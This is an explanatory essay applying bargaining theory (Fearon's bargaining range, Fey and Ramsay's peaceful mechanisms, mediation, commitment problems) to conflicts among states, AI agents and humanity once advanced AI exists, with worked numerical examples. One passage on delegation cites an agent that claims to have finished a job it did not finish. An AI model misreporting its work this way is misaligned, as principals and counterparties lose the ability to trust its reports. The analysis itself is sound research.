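# Bargaining failure and peaceful bargaining mechanisms in conflicts involving advanced AI

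## Why costly conflict is a failure of bargaining

A bargaining failure is an outcome, such as a war, that is worse for every party than some agreement they could have made. Strikes and lawsuits that go to trial are milder cases, in which the parties spend money and time on a dispute they could, in principle, have settled on the same terms at the start. Political scientists and economists have long asked why sensible people do this. More recently, researchers concerned with advanced AI have asked whether AI will make such failures rarer or more destructive, and which ways of bargaining would prevent them. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) set out much of that research programme. Transformative AI here means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

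Most of the theory goes back to a political science article, *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995), which argued that under very broad conditions two states in a dispute have some settlement available that both prefer to fighting. As long as both sides lose something by fighting, both would have done better to reach the same final result without it. Historians often explain a war by saying that its leaders thought the likely gains worth the likely losses. Fearon replied that this only explains why a state would rather fight than back down, which leaves open why the two sides didn't agree on that result beforehand.

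### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B dispute a prize, such as a territory, that is worth 1 to each of them. A deal gives A a share x and B the remaining 1 − x. If they fight instead, A wins the whole prize with probability p and B wins it with probability 1 − p. Fighting costs A cA and B cB. These costs are measured relative to the value of the prize, so the same physical damage is a smaller cost when the prize is more valuable.

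A's expected payoff from war is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − cA, or p − cA. B's is 1 − p − cB. A does at least as well from a deal as from war if x ≥ p − cA. B does at least as well if 1 − x ≥ 1 − p − cB, which rearranges to x ≤ p + cB. The interval from p − cA to p + cB is called the bargaining range. Neither side prefers war to a deal that gives A a share in this range, and both sides prefer the deal if the share is strictly inside it.

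If p = 0.6 and war costs each side 0.1, A expects 0.5 from war and B expects 0.3. These sum to 0.8 because fighting destroys 0.2 of the value. A will accept any share above 0.5, and B will concede any share up to 0.7. A deal that gives A 0.6 leaves each side 0.1 better off than war would.

The width of the range is cA + cB, which does not depend on p. If A grows stronger and p rises to 0.8, the range moves to between 0.7 and 0.9 but stays the same width. (When p is close to 0 or 1, the range is cut short because neither side can get more than the whole prize.) Relative strength therefore determines who gets the larger share, but not whether a deal exists. Both sides in the example expect a positive return from war, but the available deals return more, so a positive return is not enough to explain war, as many scholars had thought it was. Fearon similarly objected that anarchy, the absence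 of a world government that could stop states from fighting, explains why they are free to fight but not why they would pass over a settlement that both prefer to war.

The result assumes that the prize is divisible, or that the parties can make up the difference with side payments. It also assumes that neither party is risk-seeking. A party that prefers a sure half of the prize to a coin toss for all of it has even more reason to settle, but one that prefers the toss may refuse every deal. Fearon thought few leaders had ever been risk-seeking, with Hitler as a possible exception.

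Lastly, there must be one true value of p, and the parties must know that there is, even if their estimates of it differ. In Fearon's example, two players bargain over $100 and can each pay $20 to fight for the whole sum. If both think they have a one-half chance of winning, each expects fighting to be worth $30, and both would do better with any split from $31–$69 to $69–$31. If each is certain of winning, each expects fighting to be worth $80, and no division of $100 gives both that much. But two fully rational players with the same information should arrive at the same estimate, so any difference has to come from something that one knows and the other does not.

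### The vocabulary of games

In game theory, a game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and the payoff each receives for every combination of strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a combination from which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. An equilibrium can be worse for every player than some other outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard model of arms races, Clifton gives each side −1 if both disarm and −2 if both arm. If only one side arms, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. Each side gets a higher payoff by arming, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to arm, although both would prefer that neither did.

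Moving from −2 each to −1 each would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. The deals in Fearon's range are also Pareto improvements on war.

A party's type is its hidden characteristics, such as how strong its army is, how much a war would cost it, and what it would do with a victory. The other side knows at most how likely each type is.

A promise or threat is credible if others have reason to believe that the party making it will carry it out. Suppose a threatener demands money and promises to cause damage if the target refuses. Once the target has refused, causing the damage would only leave the threatener worse off, so a target who expects the threatener to be rational will refuse. Nash equilibria can include empty threats like this, so game theorists often also require that every step of a plan still be worth taking when the time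 comes. Peace offers also lack credibility when keeping them would later be against the offerer's interests. A party can turn a promise or threat into a credible commitment by, for instance, removing its own option of backing out.

With these terms it is possible to say how parties can miss a range that exists:

- Private information: one party knows something about its strength, costs or aims that the other does not, and it may gain by misrepresenting it.
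- Commitment problems: a deal fails because one party would later gain by breaking it, as when a rising power cannot bind itself not to use its future strength.
- Incompatible commitments: the parties lock in demands that they cannot all satisfy, such as 0.65 for A and 0.4 for B in the example above, each of which the other side would have accepted on its own.

The first two are Fearon's main mechanisms. His third was an indivisible prize. He found it the least convincing, and Clifton also set it aside because parties can hold a lottery over such a prize. Clifton's agenda also includes incompatible commitments as a further kind of failure.

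### What the model leaves out

A great deal depends on the cost terms. The range exists only if cA + cB is greater than zero, and that can fail.

A ruler of A may start wars that other people fight and pay for. If the ruler's personal cost is zero, the range in the example runs from 0.6 to 0.7, which is narrower but still leaves room for a deal. If the ruler profits from the war, perhaps by staying in office because of it, the cost is negative. A net gain of 0.3 would make the ruler hold out for 0.9, but B will not concede more than 0.7, so no deal is possible even if the parties are honest and trust each other. Fearon thought that leaders who escape the costs of war were very important in practice, but he left them out of his analysis.

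The same arithmetic covers spite, where one party values the other's losses, and any other goal that involves fighting for its own sake. Fearon ruled these out by assuming that both sides' costs of fighting are positive. That seems a fair approximation for human states, but for AI systems it depends on what training produces, so one would have to check it for each system.

Military analysts who have the same data may still disagree, because war is complicated and people reason imperfectly. Fearon accepted that such disagreements are real but placed them outside a strictly rational account of war. Clifton cautions that rational models may also fit some AI systems poorly. Systems with humans in the loop, or systems produced by evolution-like training, may rely on a messy set of heuristics that no utility function captures well. People in experiments regularly reject an unfair split of money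 even though refusing leaves them with nothing, which amounts to carrying out a costly threat that a purely rational player would drop. An AI system that learned from people, or by competing against other agents, might do the same. Clifton also warns that naive use of idealised models can do harm, as some critics say it did in Cold War strategy.

I would not be right, then, to read the model as a prediction that rational parties make peace.

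The bargaining argument is better used to find out why parties fail to reach a peaceful settlement. Either one of its assumptions is false, or something keeps the parties from reaching a deal that exists.

### Parties with advanced AI

The parties may be states whose power comes to depend on AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a state that is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to lastingly impose its preferred outcomes on all others. Its rival has to decide whether to attack first without knowing whether the state would use that advantage against the rival's sovereignty.

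The parties may also be AI systems that negotiate on behalf of principals, which can be people, firms or governments. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) expected that machine agents would often act for particular humans. Much of the formal work on AI bargaining fits this case best.

The two parties may also be humanity and an AI system with goals of its own. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) studies this relation, drawing on Fearon's article and later work about commitment problems. The relation is unusual by the standards of diplomacy because humans may have built the AI system and may, for a while, be able to retrain it or switch it off.

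AI could change bargaining in several ways, most obviously by speeding it up, which would leave less time for offers, checks and second thoughts. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) lists shorter decision times as a variable common to several of its paths from conflict to catastrophe, though as part of a causal model rather than a measured effect. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) provides a little experimental evidence of haste. In its baseline game, wars between language-model agents broke out after an average of 0.02 peaceful periods, so nearly always at once. This is weak evidence about bargaining, however, because the agents could only attack or do nothing.

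Advanced AI could make it either harder or easier for parties to measure each other's strength. A satellite can photograph missile silos, but the abilities of an unreleased AI model are much harder to see from outside, and its developers may not fully know them either. But Clifton lists the ability to model other agents among the things that machine intelligence may change, and parties that could examine each other closely would disagree less in their estimates of p.

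Clifton's list also includes the ability to make credible commitments and the ability to modify oneself or build successors. An agent that can rewrite itself and show others the result might be able to bind itself in ways no government can. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* classifies the devices AI systems could use to bind themselves and describes their practical problems. It is unclear whether better commitment would favour peace, because a device that makes a promise believable will usually make a threat believable too. Clifton acknowledges that research on the subject could make threats more common and more effective.

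Delegation adds another way for a commitment to fail. A principal may commit itself to fair dealing, but the agent interprets that commitment while it negotiates, so the commitment holds only if the agent interprets it correctly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this the "specification-execution gap" and gives the example of an agent that claims to have finished a job it did not finish. The other side then has to worry about both whether the principal means what it says and whether the agent will act on it.

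### From peaceful mechanisms to the 2020 agenda

Fearon explained why bargaining fails, and Fey and Ramsay (2009), in *Mechanism design goes to war*, asked whether any procedure, such as a mediation rule, an international institution or a norm, could prevent this. They used mechanism design, the part of game theory that looks for rules that would lead self-interested players to a desired outcome.

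A mechanism here takes the types of the two countries and returns a probability of war and the value to each country of the settlement if there is no war. It is peaceful if the probability of war is zero for every possible pair of types. A procedure that keeps the peace between two weak countries but breaks down when both are strong is therefore not peaceful.

The mechanism also can't force either country to accept its terms. Either country can go to war at any moment, and it will have learned something about its opponent from the offers it has received. Fey and Ramsay therefore added a condition called war consistency, which requires each settlement to give each country at least what it would expect from war, given what the negotiation has revealed. In their model, as in Fearon's, there is always some deal better than war, but a peaceful mechanism may not exist, particularly when the countries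 have private information about their strength.

Clifton applied the idea to AI in a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, taking the term from a later article, Fey and Ramsay's *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*. The agenda's goal is to find technical and governance measures that would prevent catastrophic failures of cooperation among transformative AI systems, including destructive conflict and coercion. Clifton argued that the losses from failed bargaining may grow enormously with the parties' capabilities. In the agenda, a peaceful bargaining strategy must avoid destructive conflict, and rational agents must prefer it to strategies that do not. The second condition serves roughly the same purpose as war consistency. Without it the problem would be trivial, because a rule that everyone must always surrender half the prize would count as peaceful even if some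 party expected to do better by fighting.

Clifton was not confident that AI systems would use such strategies by default. Human overseers may dictate how a system bargains, and humans do not bargain as theory prescribes. Even fully rational agents may each choose a different equilibrium and end up in conflict. Early engineering choices, such as how transparent a system is to its counterparts, may also determine which mechanisms are available later. The Center's later plan, DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, focuses on changes to how parties bargain that leave no party worse off, however they would have bargained originally. DiGiovanni likewise worries that these changes may not be adopted, because AI systems or their human overseers might lock in commitments that rule them out.

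## Private information: how it causes conflict and what a mediator can do

Even if a deal exists that both parties prefer to war, each has to work out how much the other will concede. That depends on the other side's strength and its costs of war, which the other side usually knows better and may have reasons to hide. In a simple model studied by Fearon, A takes some share of the prize, and B either accepts this or goes to war to reverse it. If A knows its own probability of winning, p, and B's cost of war, cB, it takes p + cB, which B is just willing to accept without fighting. If A does not know cB, it faces a trade-off, because a larger share is worth more to A if B accepts it but also makes B more likely to fight.

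### A demand that risks war

Suppose that each side would win a war with probability 0.5 and that both know it. War would cost A 0.1. It would cost B either 0.05 or 0.3, and only B knows which. (Since costs are relative, the low-cost B may simply be one that cares more about the territory.)

The low-cost B expects 0.45 from war, so it will let A have up to 0.55. The high-cost B expects only 0.2 and will let A have up to 0.8. A's best demand is therefore either 0.55, which both types accept, or 0.8, which only the high-cost type accepts. If the low-cost type refuses, A has to fight and expects 0.4 from war.

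Let q be the probability that B is the low-cost type. The safe demand gives A 0.55 for certain. The risky demand gives A an average of 0.8(1 − q) + 0.4q = 0.8 − 0.4q, which is more than 0.55 when q is below 0.625. So A should make the risky demand unless it is fairly confident that B is the low-cost type. If A makes the risky demand, war occurs with probability q.

At q = 0.6, A expects 0.56 from the risky demand and 0.55 from the safe one. It therefore makes the risky demand, which raises its expected payoff by 0.01 but carries a 60% chance of a war that would destroy 0.15 of the prize's value. A has calculated correctly and would make the same choice again with the same information.

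A also bears the whole loss from its ignorance. At q = 0.5, if A knew B's type, it would get 0.55 or 0.8, an average of 0.675. Without that knowledge, it gets 0.6 on average. Either way, B gets what it expects from war, which is 0.45 or 0.2 depending on its type.

Both sides in this example agree about the odds, but they can still end up at war because A is unsure how much B minds fighting. Fearon used a model of this kind to show that wars can begin without a disagreement about relative strength, which the historian Geoffrey Blainey had argued was their usual cause.

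Fey and Ramsay proved that, as in the example, a party with lower costs is at least as likely to end up at war as the same party with higher costs. This holds under any bargaining procedure, as long as only costs are hidden. Let W(c) be the chance of war for a type with cost c. A type that imitates another gets the other's settlements and chance of war, but still bears its own cost if war comes. In equilibrium, neither the 0.05 type nor the 0.3 type gains by imitating the other. Adding these two conditions leaves (0.3 − 0.05) × (W(0.05) − W(0.3)) ≥ 0, so W(0.05) must be at least as large as W(0.3). The lower-cost type may get better settlement terms, but only with a higher risk of war. Fey and Ramsay also proved that it never does worse overall than the higher-cost type.

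### Why A does not believe B

B could try to prevent the war by announcing that its cost is 0.05. If A believed this, it would demand 0.55 and there would be no war. But a high-cost B would make the same announcement, because it would then keep 0.45 of the prize instead of 0.2. A therefore learns nothing from the announcement and still demands 0.8. Game theorists call a statement like this cheap talk, because making it doesn't itself lower B's payoff.

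B would have to do something that a high-cost type would not copy even to gain 0.25, such as an expensive mobilisation. In this example the low-cost B has no reason to do this, because it gets 0.45 whether or not A believes it. A will take everything it can in either case. Costly signals are more useful when B has some bargaining power and would share in the savings from peace.

Fearon allowed that cheap talk can affect outcomes in some bargaining settings, for example by showing that a party is willing to negotiate seriously, and that parties who expect to meet often in similar disputes may want to keep a reputation for honesty. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) adds another exception. In many models a threatened state can only fight or back down, but real states also look for allies, build arms or strike first when they come to see another state as hostile. Trager's model includes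 such responses, and in it diplomatic cheap talk can change what states believe about each other's intentions. This is probably because a threat that drives its target to rearm has a downside for the state making it, so a state that doesn't mean the threat has some reason not to make it.

States hide their strengths as well as their weaknesses. Fearon's sources on the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–5 describe many Russians as contemptuous of the Japanese army, possibly because of that army's policy of secrecy. Britain, which had recently allied with Japan, knew much better what the army could do. Japan might have got better terms if Russia had respected its army, but an enemy that knows what is coming can also prepare for it. An AI developer or a state with an unreleased cyber capability would face much the same tradeoff, because showing how the capability works may let the other side patch the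 weakness it exploits.

### Hidden strength

Bargaining becomes harder when the hidden information is a party's strength. Jackson and Morelli (2009), in *The Reasons for Wars*, give an example in which A is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong A wins a war with probability 3/4, and a weak A wins with probability 1/4. To be sure of avoiding war, B must offer a strong A at least 3/4 of the prize, less A's cost of fighting. B can't tell the types apart, so a weak A will ask for the same, and B keeps at most 1/4 of the prize plus A's cost. If B fights instead, it wins with probability 1/2 on average, so it expects 1/2 of the prize less its own cost. Fighting is therefore better for B if the two costs add up to less than 1/4 of the prize.

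Hidden costs never create this difficulty by themselves. If everyone knows that A would win with probability p, a rule that always gives A the share p prevents war whatever the costs are, because each side gets what it would win on average by fighting and avoids the costs of war. In the two-type example, the rule would give each side half, and both types of B would accept. War occurs in that example because A makes the demand and expects to gain by risking war. When strength is hidden, there is no single p on which to base such a rule.

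A strong A could solve the problem by proving its strength, which might be possible for agents that can inspect each other's programs. Jackson and Morelli point out that fighting also tends to reveal who is stronger, so wars caused only by private information should end in a settlement fairly soon. Long wars suggest that something else is preventing agreement, such as the parties' inability to trust each other's promises.

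### When a peaceful settlement exists for every type

The examples so far assume particular bargaining procedures, and small changes to a procedure can change the result. Parties might alternate offers, use a go-between, or be able to attack even after a deal. Fey and Ramsay wanted results that hold for all such procedures, so they used a theorem from economics called the revelation principle.

For any equilibrium of any negotiation, we can imagine a machine that asks each party for its type and then makes the moves that type would have made. Because those moves were in the party's interest in the original negotiation, telling the machine the truth is also in its interest. So every equilibrium outcome of a negotiation is also the outcome of some scheme in which the parties report their types honestly. To show that no negotiation can always keep the peace, it is therefore enough to show that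 no such scheme can.

Fey and Ramsay illustrate this with a simple model of a crisis. Country 1 makes a challenge, and country 2 gives in or resists. If country 2 resists, country 1 fights or backs down. In the equilibrium they describe, countries with high costs of war give way and countries with low costs stand firm. The equivalent machine takes a report of costs from each country and returns the outcome. If both report low costs, there is war. If only country 1 reports low costs, country 2 gives in, and if only country 2 does, country 1 backs down. If both report high costs, country 2 gives in because it has to choose first.

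With hidden strength, the theorem leads to a simple condition on the costs of war. It needs several assumptions:

- Agreements are voluntary, so either party can still choose war.
- Both parties know both costs of war.
- Both start with the same probabilities for each type, which economists call a common prior, and a party's own type gives it no clue about the other's.
- Both agree on the function that turns a pair of types into a probability of victory.

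Suppose that some procedure keeps the peace for every pair of types. If it gave stronger types better settlements on average, weaker types could act as if they were strong without risking war. Every type of A must therefore get the same average settlement, and it must be at least what A's strongest type expects from war. The same goes for B. Such a procedure exists only if the prize is large enough to give both sides what their strongest types expect from war.

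Let sA be the probability of victory that A's strongest type expects, averaged over B's possible types, and let sB be the same for B. Together the two sides must receive at least sA − cA + sB − cB, and there is only 1 to share, so the condition is cA + cB ≥ sA + sB − 1. If it holds, a fixed split is enough. Each side's offer is the same whatever its type, so nobody learns anything from the offer that would make them want to fight.

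For example, suppose each side is equally likely to be strong or weak. Two sides of the same type each win with probability 0.5, and a strong side beats a weak one with probability 0.8. A strong side doesn't know which type it faces, so it expects to win with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65. If both sides are strong, their expectations add up to 1.3, so the total costs of conflict must be at least 0.3 for both to accept a peaceful split.

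If war costs each side 0.15, a strong side expects 0.5 from it and will accept an even split. If war costs each side only 0.1, a strong side hopes its opponent is weak and holds out for 0.55, which no procedure can give to both sides. Yet every possible pair of opponents in this example has a deal that both would prefer to war. Even two strong sides would split the prize evenly if they knew each other's strength, because each would expect only 0.4 from war.

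Fey and Ramsay also considered subsidies from a third country or an international organisation. If war costs each side 0.1, an outsider could secure peace by adding 0.1 to the prize if they don't fight, which would allow 0.55 for each side. But the outsider would have to pay this subsidy to every pair, including pairs of weak sides that would have settled for much less.

The condition also gives a rough idea of how AI might matter. If AI weapons make war ruinous for everyone, the condition becomes easier to meet. If they allow quick, low-cost attacks or greatly widen the gap between strong and weak sides, the condition becomes harder to meet. In the example, when a strong side is certain to beat a weak one, meeting the condition requires total costs of 0.5.

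### When the parties dispute the odds

Clifton's agenda identifies the shared prior and the agreed probabilities of victory as weak points of this result. Suppose war costs each side 0.15, so an even split should work, but each strong side believes there is a 0.7 probability that the other is weak. Each strong side then expects to win with probability 0.71 and rejects the even split. Total costs would have to be at least 0.42 to keep the peace.

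The parties may also agree about how likely each type is but disagree about how much strength improves the chance of winning. If A thinks that a strong side beats a weak one nine times in ten, and B thinks eight in ten, a strong A expects to win with probability 0.7 and a strong B with probability 0.65. The costs must then add up to at least 0.35. Such disagreements seem likely with new AI capabilities, because nobody has fought a war with them, so there is little experience to settle the matter.

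In theory, fully rational parties shouldn't be able to sustain such a disagreement. Fearon cites a theorem by the game theorist Robert Aumann, which implies that rational agents cannot openly hold different estimates of an event's probability once each knows the other's. The theorem assumes that both start from the same prior, which may not be true of two AI systems trained by different developers on different data.

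The parties could negotiate over the probabilities first, but each would want an estimate that favours it, so they would face another bargaining problem. The agenda suggests they might instead let a third party estimate the probabilities from public data. It leaves open what would make both parties trust that third party.

The costs of fighting may also be private. A fixed split then has to satisfy a party that is as strong and as indifferent to those costs as it could be. According to the agenda, a common prior is especially unrealistic here, and this seems right for AI systems, whose costs depend on what they value.

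Jackson and Morelli describe a further kind of uncertainty, in which a country is unsure whether its opponent is rational. Even a small chance of facing an irrational, armed opponent can lead a rational country to arm. Its opponent has the same worry and now also faces an armed country, so it arms more. In some versions of the model, both end up heavily armed and ready to strike first, although neither is irrational. Talking sometimes helps, because each wants the other to know it is rational.

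*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two main causes of war, private information and commitment problems, to a race for superintelligence. It argues that both add to the risk of a pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence, but gives more weight to commitment problems.

### What a mediator can do

Mediation can be modelled as a mechanism in which each party privately reports its type to a mediator, who then recommends a split according to a rule that both parties know in advance. Either party can still refuse and fight. Fey and Ramsay's condition applies to every procedure, including mediation. If war would do the parties too little harm, some risk of war will remain, but a mediator may be able to reduce it.

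If war costs each side 0.14 in the earlier example with strong and weak types, the total cost is 0.28, just short of the 0.3 needed. Two equal sides then each expect 0.36 from war. When a strong side meets a weak one, the strong side expects 0.66 and the weak side 0.06.

Suppose first that there is no mediator and the parties announce their types to each other. Equal types split the prize evenly, and a strong side takes 0.66 from a weak one, which is the least it will accept once it knows its opponent is weak. A weak side can then gain 0.16 by claiming to be strong, since it gets 0.66 instead of 0.5 from a weak opponent and 0.5 instead of 0.34 from a strong one. The only way to discourage this bluff is for the parties to fight some of the time when both claim to be strong. A weak side that bluffs and ends up in such a war gets 0.06 instead of 0.5. For the average loss to match the gain, about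 73% of meetings where both sides claim to be strong have to end in war. Both sides are strong a quarter of the time, so the overall risk of war is about 18%.

A mediator can use the following rule instead:

| Reports | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Both weak | An even split |
| One strong, one weak | An even split in 21 cases out of 32; otherwise 0.66 for the strong side and 0.34 for the weak one |
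| Both strong | An even split in 3 cases out of 4; otherwise the mediator ends the talks and the parties fight |

A strong side that hears "even split" doesn't know whether its opponent is strong or weak. Given the rule, the chance that the opponent is strong is 8/15. The strong side's expected payoff from war is then 8/15 × 0.36 + 7/15 × 0.66, which is exactly 0.5, so it has no reason to refuse. If it had known the opponent was weak, it would have insisted on 0.66.

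Weak sides also have less to gain by bluffing, because the strong side gets the better terms in only 11 cases out of 32, so the average gain from a bluff falls from 0.16 to 0.055. A much smaller risk of war is enough to deter bluffing, and two strong sides need to fight only a quarter of the time. The overall risk of war falls from 18% to about 6%.

These numbers illustrate a result from Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015). *Mediation and Peace* proves that a mediator who can only make recommendations can do as well as an arbitrator who can enforce decisions. The mediator does this by keeping a strong party from learning that its opponent is weak. In the example, an arbitrator who could impose any split on parties that had agreed to take part would also have to let one pair in sixteen fight. The result depends on confidential reports, and the simple forms of direct communication that the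 paper compares with mediation do worse because they are not confidential.

The mediator doesn't always reduce the risk of war. If war costs each side 0.1 in the same example, two strong sides have to fight every time and the risk of war is 25%, with or without the mediator.

The rule also works only if the mediator is willing to let some talks fail even when both sides would accept a deal. When the mediator ends the talks, each strong side can infer that the other is strong too, and both would then prefer an even split to war. A compassionate mediator would resume the talks at that point, but if the parties expected this, every weak side would claim to be strong instead of reporting honestly.

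### Why a biased mediator may be more believable

In *Which Side Are You On?*, Kydd (2003) studied a mediator who has some information about the parties' resolve and can pass it on, but is not bound by any rule. Kydd showed that such a mediator may be useless if they are impartial and only want to prevent war, even though people tend to think mediators should be impartial.

In the demand example from the start of the section, suppose that the mediator has learned B's cost and advises A. If B's cost is 0.05, the mediator will warn A to ask for only 0.55. But a mediator who cares only about peace will give the same warning when B's cost is 0.3, because the smaller demand is always safer. A knows this, so it ignores the advice.

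Now suppose that the mediator wants A to do well. If B's cost is 0.3, the mediator will tell A to demand 0.8, since that is best for A. If B's cost is 0.05, demanding 0.8 would lead to war and leave A with 0.4, so the mediator will advise A to demand 0.55. A can believe this advice because the mediator would have recommended 0.8 if B's cost had been 0.3. There is then no war in either case.

A high-cost B would not confide in this mediator, so Kydd's argument for bias applies only when the mediator can get its information some other way. Hörner, Morelli and Squintani's mediator gets its information from the parties and needs no bias, because it follows a rule that the parties know. Which result is relevant depends largely on whether the parties can be sure that the mediator will follow its rule.

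### When more information makes conflict worse

Mediation works in the example above partly because the mediator withholds some information. Two theoretical papers from 2026 describe other cases in which more information can do harm.

Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, consider a defender, an attacker, and an AI system that tries to help the defender. In one of their examples, the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. The attacker doesn't know which, and chooses between a major attack, a minor attack and no attack. The payoffs are as follows, with the defender's first:

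| Attacker's choice | Against a strong defender | Against a weak defender |
|---|---|---|
| Major attack | 0, −2 | −10, 3 |
| Minor attack | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| No attack | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |

Without the AI, the attacker can only compare average payoffs, which are 0.5 for a major attack, 1.5 for a minor attack, and 1 for no attack. It chooses the minor attack, and the defender gets 2.

Now suppose an AI knows the defender's type and can prove it publicly. If the defender is strong, the AI will prove it, because the attacker then stays away and the defender gets 3. The attacker knows this, so it takes the AI's silence to mean that the defender is weak and launches a major attack, which leaves the weak defender with −10. Across both types, the defender now averages −3.5 instead of 2, even though the AI is honest, competent and on the defender's side.

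The defender would be better off if the AI could commit in advance to saying nothing. Without that commitment, the AI can't stay silent when the defender is strong, because speaking is then clearly better.

This seems to contradict Jackson and Morelli, who argue that proof of strength prevents war. The results differ because the attacker and defender in this game cannot make a deal. Suppose they could make one and would both keep it, and that the payoffs were in money. A weak defender could then pay the attacker 1 to settle for the minor attack. The attacker would get 3, as much as from a major attack, and the defender would keep 1, which would bring the defender's average back to 2. Being able to prove one's strength is therefore most dangerous where the parties cannot bargain or cannot trust a bargain.

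Telling only the defender doesn't always help either. In another example, the AI privately tells the defender a fact that makes a bolder move worthwhile. The attacker expects the bolder move and changes its own plan, so the defender gets a payoff of 2 instead of 3. All of these examples show that an informed AI can do harm, but their payoffs were chosen to make that point, so they don't measure how often it would happen in practice.

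*Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (Sorokin and Winter, 2026) studies brinkmanship, in which two parties escalate until one concedes or a disaster hits both. Neither controls when a disaster happens. The party that concedes gets 1, the winner gets 1 plus its private benefit from winning, and both get 0 in a disaster. The information studied is each party's knowledge of its own benefit, and neither learns anything about the other.

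If each party knows only that its benefit averages v, the probability of peace is 2/(2 + v). The derivation measures escalation in units of disaster risk, so that disaster arrives at rate 1. In equilibrium, a party must be indifferent between conceding and holding on a little longer. Holding on risks its safe payoff of 1 but brings an extra v if the other party concedes. The risk and the gain balance if the other party concedes at rate 1/v. When both parties concede at that rate, a concession arrives at rate 2/v, so the probability that it comes before a disaster is (2/v)/(2/v + 1) = 2/(2 + v). For v = 5, this is only 0.286.

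If each party instead learns its own exact benefit, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, the average is still 5 but the probability of peace rises to 0.533. A party that finds it has little to gain gives up early, and one early concession is enough to end the crisis. Sorokin and Winter prove that if the parties start out alike, better self-knowledge on both sides always makes peace more likely. A small improvement on one side helps half as much as the same improvement on both.

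Better information can make peace less likely if the parties start out unequally informed. In one example, both benefits lie between 0 and 1. One party knows its own benefit exactly, while the other knows little more than that its benefit is about 0.5. The poorly informed party nearly always gives in almost at once, so the probability of peace is above 0.9999. If that party also learns its benefit exactly, the probability falls to about 0.87. An AI adviser that improved only the less informed side's judgement could therefore make a crisis more dangerous, although its client might well gain by standing firm. However, the model has no offers or settlements, so it fits a standoff better than a negotiation.

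### What an AI mediator would need

An AI mediator could process far more evidence than a diplomat and work at the speed of the systems it mediates between, but the success of mediation in these models does not depend on processing power. Mattsson and colleagues assume that both players trust their AI, and mention AI mediators only as a possible extension.

The parties would have to be sure that the mediator will keep their reports secret before they report honestly. An honest report that a country is militarily weak would be valuable to its enemy. If one party's firms built the mediator, or its data centres run it, the other party has good reason to expect a leak and to lie. The outcome of one dispute could also reveal a party's private information in the next, so the mediator shouldn't carry over what it has learned.

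An AI mediator would also need to follow a fixed rule that includes a real chance of ending the talks. An AI could do this better than a human mediator, who may find it very hard to walk away from two parties on the brink of war. A program can follow the result of a lottery whose odds its designers set beforehand, provided both sides can check that it is the program they agreed to. But a general-purpose AI trained to prevent harm might always propose one more round of talks. Both sides would also expect it to exaggerate the other's resolve, as they would with Kydd's impartial mediator.

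If the parties cannot verify such a rule, each might prefer to have its own AI adviser look at the evidence and tell it when to hold back. Kydd's argument suggests that a party would believe its own adviser more readily than a neutral one. But the adviser would need information about the other side, which the other side would have little reason to provide.

Finally, someone has to estimate the probabilities that a mediator's rule for splitting the prize depends on: how likely each type is and how often strong sides beat weak ones. An AI could estimate these from public data, as the agenda suggests for third parties in general, but the data may contain little information about capabilities that developers keep secret, and measuring an AI system's strength is also difficult. A party that thinks the estimate undervalues it can still refuse the recommendation and fight.

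## Shifting power: why promises of peace are not believed

Mediators and honest reports help only when the parties fight because they lack information. Two sides that know everything about each other can still go to war if one of them is growing stronger. The stronger it becomes, the more it will gain by breaking any promise it makes now, and the other side can foresee this.

Fearon described this problem in 1995. Powell later argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* that political scientists had neglected it and focused instead on private information, which explains long wars poorly. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, long enough for each side to have learned what the other can do.

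Private information is also an odd explanation for the war in 1939. As British leaders learned more about Hitler's aims after Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, they became less willing to accommodate him, so better information made war more likely. If ignorance had caused the war, Britain would have been willing to meet Hitler's demands and would have offered too little only because it misjudged them.

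### A two-period example

Suppose two sides are in dispute over a prize worth 1 today and another worth 1 tomorrow. If they fight today, the winner takes both prizes and the war costs each side 0.1. The rising side would win a war today with probability 0.3, but one tomorrow with probability 0.9. Both sides know these numbers.

If the two sides fight today, the declining side expects 2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3, and the rising side expects 2 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.5. The war destroys 0.2, so both sides would prefer some deals to fighting. For example, the declining side could take all of today's prize and 0.4 of tomorrow's, which would give it 1.4 and leave 0.6 for the rising side.

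But tomorrow the rising side can expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from a war over the second prize, so it will no longer settle for 0.6. The declining side can expect 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 from that war, so threatening to fight gives it no leverage. If the rising side sets the terms tomorrow, the declining side gets at most 1.0 from peace, all of it from today's prize. It therefore fights today, because it can expect 1.3 from doing so.

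The rising side's future strength hurts it. If its chance of winning tomorrow were only 0.6, the declining side could expect 0.3 from a war tomorrow, so a peaceful deal tomorrow would have to give it at least that much. Peace would then be worth 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 to the declining side, just enough to match war, and the rising side would get 0.7 instead of 0.5. The rising side would therefore give up some of its future strength if it could.

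These figures apply if the rising side has all the bargaining power tomorrow and concedes only what its opponent could get by fighting. The declining side does better if it has all the bargaining power, because the rising side then keeps only what it could get by fighting. The table shows the most that the declining side can get from peace in each case, while war today always gives it 1.3.

| Rising side's chance of winning tomorrow | Peace, if the rising side sets tomorrow's terms | Peace, if the declining side sets them |
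|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

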